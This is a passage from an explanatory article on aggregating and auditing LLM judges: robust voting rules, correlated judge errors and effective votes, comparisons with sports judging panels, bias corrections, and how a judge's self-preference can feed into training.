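When judges score only one quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median. When they score several, it can identify an odd combination of scores that separate medians would miss, such as a 0 and a 5 from one judge on two qualities that the rest score at about 2.5 each. Like the median, the geometric median stays within a limited distance of the correct score as long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupted.

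Acharya and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight judges, mostly in panels of three, by replacing some of the judges' scores with artificial failures. In one test, they replaced 30 percent of a panel's scores with random combinations of the minimum and maximum. On a scale of 0 to 4, the typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The rules performed about equally well for two other kinds of failure, all zeros and inverted scores.

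The most dramatic result came from scores far outside the 0 to 4 scale. With 40 percent of the scores corrupted, the average had a typical error of about 4,951 points, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. But checking that each score is within the scale would catch most of these failures, and even an error of 9.2 makes the result useless. If each of three judges fails independently 40 percent of the time, at least two fail on 35 percent of the answers, and the geometric median's guarantee doesn't apply to those answers.

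There is still a good practical case for a robust rule because judges sometimes fail. The judges' replies were unreadable 0.6 percent of the time on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another, where the smallest judge failed a third of the time. When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median increased the error by less than 1 percent in the median case and by at most 6.4 percent. When the researchers replaced scores with ordinary, unbiased noise, the plain average did slightly better.

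None of these tests resembles mild, steady favouritism. A judge that adds half a standard deviation to every answer from its own family returns readable, plausible scores. The geometric median guarantees only that the result's error will be within some multiple of the honest judges' typical error, and a result can easily meet that condition while including this judge's share of the bias.

### Errors that judges share

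The rules above all raise the score by a full point if every judge gives one point too many, so they do nothing about an error that the whole panel makes. Judges don't have to agree completely for this to be a problem. Suppose that $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

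The first term in the brackets comes from the judges' individual variances, and the second from the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of judges. An average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.18 votes. More judges hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/r$:

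| Judges | Effective votes if $r$ = 0.391 | Effective votes if $r$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 4.44 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 5.00 |

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had also given an answer, and Kohli used their most common answer as the gold label.

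A unanimous verdict from a panel of models is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' errors are not independent. All nine judges were right on 29 percent of the pairs and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, they should have all been wrong on less than one pair in the whole set. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of these verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

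Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
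| RewardBench (comparing answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never meaningfully better than its best member. On the MNLI pairs, six of the nine judges lowered the panel's accuracy, which rose when Kohli removed them. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

Ambiguity may explain some of the judges' shared error, but not most of it. People often disagreed about these sentences, and when 100 people split almost evenly, a judge that picks the minority answer isn't clearly wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

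Newer judges do not seem to be much more independent. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between 2026 models from different companies. At that correlation, a panel of nine would have about 2.1 effective votes. In Kohli's study, using judges from different companies also helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

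### Human panels and larger panels

By the same measure, panels of people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This comparison favours the people, though. Kohli didn't have actual panels, so he drew ten answers at random from the 100 available for each pair of sentences. Answers drawn this way can be wrong together because the question is hard, but they don't capture the tendency of certain raters to make the same mistakes. The gold label was also the majority view of the same group of people, so an error that most of them made would count as correct. The true advantage of human panels is probably smaller, but it's hard to say by how much.

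Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, increased the panel to 32 models on the same three kinds of sentence task and found that it had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the panel's split of votes with the split among people, which keeps information that right-or-wrong scoring loses. If 60 percent of people choose one answer and 30 percent another, a good panel should split about the same way. The 32 models matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, with estimates of 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 for the three tasks. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

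Those estimates hold the models' average similarity fixed, so a panel of less similar models could do better. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker, more unusual ones slightly improved accuracy.

### Why better voting rules do not help much

Giving more weight to judges who seem better or more independent does not always improve on a simple majority vote. Kohli tried several ways of doing this, including the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without using the correct answers. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority. When judges share mistakes, the method can count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

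Another method weighted judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers, which a panel normally wouldn't have. It reached 72.2 percent accuracy on MNLI. The best result from either method closed about 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

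Weighting the judges' verdicts can help when a minority is right, but only if the method can identify which minority to trust, and it can't correct an error when all the judges give the same wrong verdict. The prediction for independent judges is also a demanding standard, because it assumes that equally accurate judges could make unrelated errors, and nobody has shown how to build such judges. But the comparison with the best single judge is just as discouraging, and it doesn't depend on this prediction.

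*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that majority voting by a panel of identical or similar judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because the votes aren't independent.

### Why an earlier study found that panels work

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, helped to make panels of models popular. They combined three small models of the time, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4. For questions with a known answer, they measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa:

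| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 and cost less than a seventh as much. But it was only slightly better than its best member on two sets of questions and slightly worse on the third. GPT-4 was also easier to beat than its reputation suggested, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

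The two studies mostly agree. Verga and colleagues show that a panel can beat a large single judge and is usually better than its average member. Kohli shows that a panel rarely beats its best member by much and often loses to it. The best judge changed with the task in both studies, and a developer may not know in advance which one it will be. In that case, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad judge.

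Under the same formula, a small panel is worth using but not worth enlarging much. At a correlation of 0.391, going from one judge to three reduces the error variance by about 41 percent, while going from three to nine removes only another 14 percent of the original variance. Acharya and colleagues likewise found that accuracy stopped improving noticeably after three judges.

A panel can also help with self-preference, because each judge favours a different candidate. Verga and colleagues compared the judges' scores for each candidate with human scores. The gap varied less across candidates for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points) than for GPT-3.5 (6.1 points). On one of the two question sets, each candidate that also served as a judge scored itself more generously than any other judge did.

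But averaging dilutes these biases without removing them. If each of three judges overrates its own answers by 6 points and grades everyone else fairly, the panel overrates all three by 2 points. The comparison among the three is fair, but a fourth model that isn't on the panel has a 2-point disadvantage. If strong models from different companies also favour one another's style, the fourth model's disadvantage is larger.

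### Judges who see each other's marks

The judges discussed so far marked separately. When judges can see one another's marks, their marks tend to move closer together. Heiniger and Mercier cite a gymnastics experiment by Boen and colleagues in which certified judges watched videos of vaults in small panels. Their marks varied less when they knew their colleagues' marks, and the effect continued after the feedback stopped. This suggests that the judges were using their colleagues' marks to work out the right standard, not just trying to avoid standing out.

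The rules now limit this in real competitions. The 2009 gymnastics code prohibits judges from seeing the other judges' marks before or after giving their own, according to *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent...?* (Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues, 2013). But judges see the final execution score after each routine, so they can still learn whether they are marking high or low.

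Judges can agree more closely without being more accurate. Bučar Pajek and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between most pairs of judges at the 2011 European championships. Much of this correlation is desirable, because good judges should all give high marks to good routines. The effective number of votes depends on the correlation between the judges' errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the correct marks. Heiniger and Mercier use the panel's median as the correct mark, so if judges copy each other's mistakes, their measured errors shrink.

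Developers sometimes let model judges discuss an answer, hoping they will correct each other. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus*, using six small and medium-sized models on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries. In the main version, they told one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. The two copies scored the work separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two.

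The table gives the typical distance from the human scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, discussing | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, discussing | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Strict and lenient judges, discussing without seeing scores | 1.040 | 0.994 |

A single judge was the most accurate. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the assigned roles, since two neutral judges did nearly as well as one on the summaries and only somewhat worse on the essays. The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one, and the average score after discussion was well below the midpoint of the scores the two gave alone. Judges who shared their reasons but not their scores ended up further apart and less accurate.

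These judges had little to learn from each other, because both were copies of the same model. Song and colleagues also tried pairs of different models, but no pair was more accurate than the best single judge. The results might be better with stronger models, or on tasks where one judge can point out a definite mistake. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) includes an example of the opposite risk, that a judge will pick up misleading information. To test for bandwagon bias, the tendency to go along with a supposed majority, the researchers added a misleading statement to the question, and the judge mentioned it in its verdict.

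Discussion also makes favouritism harder to remove. Suppose one of nine judges gives a related model an extra 10 points, and the other eight each raise their own marks by one point after seeing that mark. The plain average rises by 2 points instead of 1.1. Trimming can drop the first judge's mark, but the extra point remains in all the others. The bias would also look smaller, because the first judge is now 9 points above the rest instead of 10. Model judges see one another's marks only if a developer shows them, so the developer can avoid this by collecting every judge's mark before any discussion.

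## Choosing, excluding and auditing judges

Taking a trimmed mean or median of the judges' marks doesn't remove a mild bias or one that most of the panel shares. Sports federations therefore also try to control who sits on a panel, and some check the judges' marks afterwards.

### Who picks the judges

National federations pick the judges in figure skating, while the international federation picks them in ski jumping. Zitzewitz compared the two sports in 2006 and found that skating federations tended to pick judges with the largest past bias towards their own athletes, while ski jumping's central body tended to pick those with the smallest.

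Ski jumping judges were less biased at minor competitions than at major ones, and Zitzewitz suggests that they were protecting their chances of being selected for events such as the Olympics. If so, a judge's clean record is partly a result of knowing that others were watching. Skating judges were more biased at minor competitions, possibly because of pressure from their federations. The two sports differ in more than who selects the judges, so selection may not explain the whole contrast.

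After the 2002 scandal, skating officials discussed letting the International Skating Union choose the judges, but apparently did not adopt the idea. At major championships, a draw decides which countries have a judge, but each federation still nominates its own judge. At Grand Prix events, the host invites the whole panel.

Central selection doesn't guarantee good judges either. The international gymnastics federation used to add hand-picked "reference judges" to its panels and give their marks more power. Heiniger and Mercier found that the reference judges were no more accurate than the ordinary judges, and recommended that the federation stop giving the reference judges extra power.

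Whoever runs an evaluation normally chooses the judge model. A developer needs accurate grades to decide which version of a model to keep, but would like high ones for a launch announcement. Independent researchers mostly have to consider money and convenience. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of how much information a judge model needs, used three commercial judges and dropped a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), all the agents and judges came from one proprietary model family. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore can't separate the faults of model judges in general from the faults of that family.

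A team choosing a judge model could accidentally do much the same as a skating federation that sends its most loyal judge. If the team tries several judge models, expects its own model to rank near the top, and keeps the judge whose ranking looks most sensible, it will tend to keep one that favours its own model.

A better approach is to test the judges first. Yang and colleagues count a judge as objective if it reliably recognises clearly better answers and its self-preference is within 0.08 of zero. Of their 20 models, only DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B met both criteria.

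Even these three may not be neutral on every task. For Grok-4-Fast on text-generation tasks, the study gives a bias of 0.17 in one table and 0.096 in another, both over the limit. The test also doesn't measure family preference, so a judge could pass it and still favour models from its own family.

### Redrawing the Olympic panels

Another approach is to accept that some judges are biased and keep them from scoring athletes they have a stake in. Liu and Shen used the disputed ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics to estimate how much difference this might make.

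With a pool of 13 judges, the draw for the first segment can produce 715 panels. There are then 126 ways to choose the five judges who return for the second segment, which makes 90,090 possible pairs of panels. In the real event, the draw put the French judge on both panels and the American judge only on the second.

Liu and Shen first simulated the contest with judges who had no national bias. Each judge gave a couple its actual score plus a random error, sized to match the disagreement among judges at the event. The French couple still lost the title in about a third of the simulations because the contest was close.

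Liu and Shen then added the biases estimated from championships and Olympics with randomly drawn panels: each federation's compatriot premium, the competitor penalty and the extra marks, if any, for other judges' compatriots. Judges who had actually served on a panel kept their real scores, adjusted slightly for their new colleagues. For the others, Liu and Shen took the average score from judges whose federations had no competitor in the top three and added the estimated biases. They ran the calculation with and without random errors.

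| Event | Title changes, honest disagreement only | Title changes, with estimated biases |
|---|---|---|
| Ice dance | 32–34% | 45–57% |
| Women | 14–19% | 20–27% |

In the men's and pairs events, where the champions won by more than ten points, no redraw with biases changed the winner.

The last column does not isolate the effect of bias. The 57 percent for ice dance comes from the version without random errors, and the versions with them gave about 45 percent. Honest disagreement alone gave 32 to 34 percent, so bias adds a little over ten percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two simulations start from different estimates of how good each couple was.

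The effect of particular judges is clearer. With random errors included, the French couple led each segment on the following shares of the possible panels:

| Judges on the panel | Rhythm dance | Free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

Liu and Shen propose keeping the federations of the leading skaters off the judging panel where possible. The International Skating Union already bars members of the technical panel at the Olympics from serving in a discipline if a skater from their own federation is expected to finish in the top five. A similar rule for judges would have to apply before the draw of federations, because removing five judges from a pool of 13 would leave eight, one too few for a panel.

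As a fallback, they suggest seating either all the contenders' judges or none. Seating them all cancels opposing biases only if those biases are about the same size. In the table, the French couple still did considerably better with both judges on the panel than with neither, probably because the simulation used the French judge's real marks, which strongly favoured the couple.

### Barring related models from judging

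The equivalent rule for models would bar a judge from grading candidates from its own family. This would remove self-preference and family preference in the strict sense, and it would deal with the panels Awuni and colleagues warned about, where one judge is related to one of the candidates. The rule would be harder to apply to models than it is in skating.

Skating organizers can keep a federation's judges off the panel for a whole event because dozens of other federations are available. If a benchmark compares models from all the leading developers, barring every related judge from the whole benchmark would exclude all the strongest judges. Its organizers could instead bar each judge only from grading models related to it, but then different panels would grade different candidates.

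Suppose developers A, B and C each supply one judge and one candidate, and all three candidates deserve 80 points. Judge A is strict and gives everyone 74, while judges B and C give everyone 80. If no judge can grade its own developer's candidate, judges B and C grade candidate A, which averages 80. Candidates B and C each have judge A on their panel and average 77. Candidate A wins by three points because the strict judge grades only its rivals. To correct for this, evaluators have to estimate each judge's general strictness, as the regressions in sport do.

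Researchers can also easily overlook a model related to a judge. Yang and colleagues write that they left the families of their two scoring models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of the test. But two of the 20 models they tested were versions of Gemma, and Google develops both Gemma and Gemini. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, some of the Gemma answers that the study counted as equal to their rivals were slightly worse, and the study has underestimated how much the Gemma models favour themselves.

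Barring judges from a candidate's own developer also does nothing about similar models from different companies, whose errors can be as closely correlated as those of models from the same company. Candidates that resemble most of the remaining judges may still get extra marks, which would give mainstream models an advantage over unusual ones. This bias is harder to notice because no judge shares a developer with the candidate it favours.

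Barring a judge does the most harm when that judge is the best one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that as models improve, evaluating their answers takes stronger judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* how badly a weaker judge can err.

A judge can give the better candidate a lower score without favouring either one. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks a candidate's answer correct if it matches its own. Candidate A gets those 70 right and ten more, and candidate B gets those 70 right and 20 more. The judge agrees with A on the 70 questions they both get right and the 20 they both get wrong, so A scores 90. It agrees with B on the same 70 but on only ten shared mistakes, so B scores 80.

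This complete reversal requires the candidates to correctly answer every question that the judge answers correctly. Real models only come close to that, but their rankings are still distorted. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Llama scored 79 percent, the ranking changed a great deal.

Barring a related judge is therefore a good rule when the next best judge is nearly as accurate. If only a related judge can follow the candidate's work, it may be better to keep that judge and measure its bias.

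### How gymnastics audits its judges

The international gymnastics federation began work on its Judge Evaluation Program in 2006, and Heiniger and Mercier later rebuilt its statistics. The program gives judges feedback, helps the federation choose them for the Olympics and looks for signs of cheating.

The program compares each mark with a control score, the best available estimate of what the routine deserved. Ideally, that estimate comes from outside judges and a video review, but Heiniger and Mercier mostly had to use the median mark.

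Since judges agree more closely on better routines, the program estimates the typical error $\hat{\sigma}_d$ for each apparatus $d$ and control score $c$:

$$\hat{\sigma}_d(c) = \max\left(\alpha_d + \beta_d e^{\gamma_d c},\ 0.05\right)$$

The constants $\alpha_d$, $\beta_d$ and $\gamma_d$ come from past competitions. The minimum of 0.05 prevents the estimate from falling to zero for a near-perfect routine, which would make any disagreement look enormous. If judge $j$ gives performance $p$ a mark of $s_{pj}$, and its control score is $c_p$, the judge's marking score for that performance is

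$$m_{pj} = \frac{s_{pj} - c_p}{\hat{\sigma}_d(c_p)}$$

In men's artistic gymnastics, a judge who gives 0.3 points too many gets a marking score of about 1 if the routine is worth 7.0 and 3.3 if it is worth 9.5.

A judge's overall score is the square root of the average squared marking score:

$$M_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} m_{pj}^2}$$

A perfect judge scores 0, and one whose error is always the typical size scores 1. The score squares each error, so large errors count heavily. A judge who gets nine routines exactly right and misses the tenth by 3.3 typical errors scores 1.05, slightly worse than one who is off by the typical amount every time. The program also flags individual marks as outliers, and it takes a smaller error to trigger a flag for a more accurate judge.

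Heiniger and Mercier considered scoring judges on whether they ranked the gymnasts in the right order, but dropped the idea. Depending on the settings, such scores either penalized judges for a momentary lapse at the wrong time or gave the federation no information beyond what the marking score already provided.

The overall score measures accuracy well but favouritism poorly. Suppose a judge makes errors of typical size and also raises compatriots' marks by 0.68 of a typical error, the average premium among the best male gymnasts. If one routine in ten is by a compatriot, the judge's overall score rises only from 1.00 to about 1.02. To find the bias, the federation has to compare the judge's marking scores for compatriots with those for everyone else, keeping the plus and minus signs. An audit that reports only a judge model's overall accuracy can miss favouritism for the same reason.

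The control score is the other weak point, because the panel's median includes any bias the judges share. A control score from video review is better, but Heiniger and Mercier warn that it can also be biased if the reviewers know who the judges were and what marks they gave.

Heiniger and Mercier later applied the method to eight sports, again with the median as the control score. In seven of them, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection. In dressage, they disagreed more about the better performances, which suggests that they have different ideas of what makes a performance good. A dressage judge whose scores are far from the median may therefore just hold a minority view.

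### Mixing in answers with known verdicts

Evaluators of judge models can often do better than a median by slipping answers with known verdicts into the judge's work. These show how often the judge passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. If the two rates are $t$ and $f$, and the judge passes a share $P$ of a candidate's answers, the share that is really correct is

$$b = \frac{P - f}{t - f}$$

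Suppose two candidates are each right 70 percent of the time. The judge passes 95 percent of correct answers from both, but it passes 20 percent of wrong answers from an unrelated candidate and 40 percent from one related to the judge. The unrelated candidate scores 72.5 and the related candidate scores 78.5. Using the judge's pass rates for each candidate in the formula brings both scores back to 70.

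An auditor who pools the test answers from both candidates would find that the judge passes 30 percent of wrong answers, and would apply that rate to both. The corrected scores would then be about 65 and 75, widening the gap from 6 points to 9. Testing the judge on answers already known to be right or wrong helps correct for family preference only if the auditor calculates the judge's error rates separately for each candidate's answers.

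An auditor needs roughly 550 wrong answers from each candidate to detect, at the usual level of significance, that a judge passes 20 percent of one candidate's wrong answers and 25 percent of another's. A candidate that is right 95 percent of the time would have to answer about 11,000 questions to produce 550 wrong answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that builds the two rates into the estimate and can allow for a judge that is better on some kinds of answers than on others. With any of these methods, the known answers have to resemble the rest of the work, because a judge that grades arithmetic fairly may still favour its own style in essays.

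Reporting how often a judge agrees with experts is not enough. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ could overrate or underrate a candidate by as much as $1 - r$. In the worst case, it overrates one candidate and underrates another by that much, so only a gap larger than $2(1 - r)$ guarantees that the higher-scoring candidate is better. Good judges reached about 85 percent agreement on a well-known test of chat models. At that rate, the gap would have to exceed 30 percentage points. Real judges seldom err that much, but leading models are often only a point or two apart.

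### How many human labels a judge can save

If humans can grade a small random sample of answers, there is a simpler correction. The judge grades everything, the humans grade the sample, and the average difference between the two on the sample is added to the judge's overall score:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict, $s$ is the human verdict (1 for correct and 0 for wrong), $n$ is the size of the human sample and $N$ is the number of other answers. If the judge passes 78.5 percent of 10,000 answers, and in a sample of 200 it passes 157 where the humans pass 140, its pass rate in the sample is 8.5 points too high, so the corrected score is 78.5 − 8.5 = 70 percent.

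The result is right on average however biased the judge is, so this method handles self-preference without anyone having to explain it. What a bad judge costs is precision. With the judge's results weighted in the best way and an unlimited supply of its verdicts, each human label is worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The judge in the earlier example, which passes 95 percent of its relative's correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, has a $\tau$ of about 1.6. The 200 human labels are then as good as 320 without the judge.

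Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, $\tau$ cannot exceed 2. Evaluators therefore need at least half as many human labels as they would without the judge, no matter how many verdicts it provides or which debiasing method they use.

Suppose, for example, that the candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also gives 90 correct verdicts out of 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten of the candidate's wrong answers, and its own ten errors are all rejections of correct answers. Half of its 20 rejections are then wrong, and nobody can tell which without checking. Here $\tau$ is 1.8. It is lower if the judge misses some of the candidate's mistakes instead.

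In tests on MMLU and the MT-Bench conversations, the researchers found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to methods guaranteed to be unbiased for any judge. A method that relies on an assumption about the judge's errors could save more, but it could give a wrong answer if the assumption is false.

The limit matters most for new models that may be better than every available judge. It also matters when an evaluator replaces a strong judge related to the model being graded with a weaker, unrelated one, because the weaker judge's verdicts may be less useful after correction than the stronger judge's would have been. If there are enough human labels to correct the bias, accuracy is a better reason to choose a judge than independence.

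### Pulling judges towards the consensus

Human labels are expensive and judges can replace only some of them, so researchers have also tried to correct judges without human labels. UDA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the judges' average ranking as the standard.

Each judge compares pairs of answers and keeps its own table of Elo ratings. Normally, every comparison changes the ratings according to the same rule:

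$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $R_i$ is candidate $i$'s rating, $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\hat{p}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply. The constant $K$, set at 32, controls how much one result changes the rating.

UDA adds a small neural network that adjusts each comparison by changing $K$ and replacing the win or loss with a value between the two. The network receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same request, so it can detect when the judge has chosen the answer most like its own. Training moves each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings of all ten judges.

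Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 500 requests and tested it on 100 new ones that people had also graded:

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 194.0 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71.0 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 65.6 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges, ordinary Elo | – | 0.89 |

UDA reduced the spread by 63 percent and brought the judges closer to the human scores. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21 percent lower and 56 percent higher than the other judges did. Afterwards the range was from 15 percent lower to 4 percent higher.

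The plain average of the ten judges did better than the corrected judges individually. UDA is therefore mainly useful for someone who can run only one judge after the network has been trained. The correlations are imprecise because there were only ten candidates to rank.

In the third row, which leaves out the judge's own answer as an input, the judges agreed with each other even more than under full UDA but agreed with people less than before any correction. An auditor who looked only at the spread among judges would therefore have chosen the version that agreed least with people.

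Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share. They also offer a proof, for a simplified version of the method, that moving judges towards their average never increases their total bias. But the total can stay the same while an accurate judge becomes biased. If nine judges overrate a model by 50 points and the tenth is exactly right, the total bias is 450 points. Moving all ten to the average makes each of them, including the accurate one, overrate the model by 45 points, which is still 450 in total.

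The choice of judges also matters. Three of the ten were GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and five of the study's seven authors list Zhipu as an affiliation. Any preference these three models share for one another's answers has a weight of three tenths in the standard that UDA trains every judge to meet. That doesn't mean anyone picked the panel to favour GLM, and a developer will naturally use the models it has at hand.

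### Asking the judge narrower questions

The mitigation by Yang and colleagues needs no human labels or other judges. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and must pick a winner on each. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can easily sway a judge's general impression, but is less likely to sway its decision on a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

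The researchers tried this on four models that strongly preferred their own answers, and the bias fell by 31.5 percent on average. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three must have been only 10 to 19 percent, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Even LongCat stayed slightly above their limit of 0.08 for an objective judge. The models could still recognise clearly better answers. Asking them to reason step by step instead sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

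It isn't clear which part of the procedure helps. The study describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10, but the baseline figures match those from its earlier test, in which the judge chose between two answers. Taking a majority of five choices could increase the bias. If a judge picks its own answer 60 percent of the time on each question, and the five choices are independent, its own answer wins the majority 68 percent of the time. The method can work only if the narrower questions reduce the bias by more than the majority vote adds.

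## Model grades in training, evaluation and monitoring

Developers use judge models' verdicts to train and rank other models, and to decide whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may take an action. Controlled tests show that bias can distort all three uses. There is much less evidence that it has harmed a working system. The most worrying possibility is that the bias grows over repeated rounds of training, but this is still a projection.

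### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also have the judge pick the better answer from each of many pairs, then train the model to favor the chosen answers over the rejected ones, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Either way, the model learns to produce the kinds of answers the judge rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake.

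*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which is about agents that improve themselves using a judge's feedback, gives an example of such a mistake. An agent correctly identified a sentence about term and renewal as the main problem in a text. The judge marked this as a failure because the agent hadn't flagged a stray piece of punctuation. A human expert pointed out that the judge had treated a typo as more important than a three-year commercial lock-in. An agent trained on verdicts like this one would learn to look for typos. The mistake was bad judging rather than favouritism, but training would reinforce favouritism in the same way.

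### How a small bias could grow

Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, and the judge slightly favours one because it resembles the judge's own. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the model learns to imitate the winners. Let $p$ be the share of answers in the favoured style. If that style wins a fraction $0.5 + b$ of the pairs that contain both styles, the share after one round is

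$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)(0.5 + b) = p + 2b\,p(1-p)$$

The term $p^2$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are in the favoured style, and $2p(1-p)$ is the share with one answer in each style. If the bias is 5 percentage points and the two styles start out equally common, the favoured style makes up 52.5 percent of answers after one round, 73 percent after ten and 89 percent after twenty.

The change would barely show in the judge's own scores. After twenty rounds, the judge would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's only 52 percent of the time, even though one style had almost disappeared.

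In this example the change does no harm, because the styles are equally good. If the other style is better, so that a fair judge would choose it in a fraction $0.5 + q$ of mixed pairs, $b$ in the last expression becomes $b - q$. The worse style then spreads only if the bias $b$ is larger than the difference in quality $q$. A 5-point bias can't promote answers that a fair judge would reject 60 percent of the time, but it can gradually promote answers that are slightly worse.

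The bias might also grow if the developer uses the newly trained model as the next judge. Judges tend to favour text they find predictable, and training has just made the favoured style more predictable to the new model. Many training methods slow this process by penalising a model for drifting far from its starting point, and developers also mix in other data. The net effect is unclear, because no experiment seems to have followed self-preference through several rounds of training on a judge's verdicts. The closest evidence comes from models trained on text that a judge or a related model wrote.

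### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. A judge related to the stronger model may inflate the student's grades, even if the student comes from a different company. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three such relationships: the judge can be the stronger model itself, one can descend from the other (by further training or by training on its output), or the two can belong to the same family.

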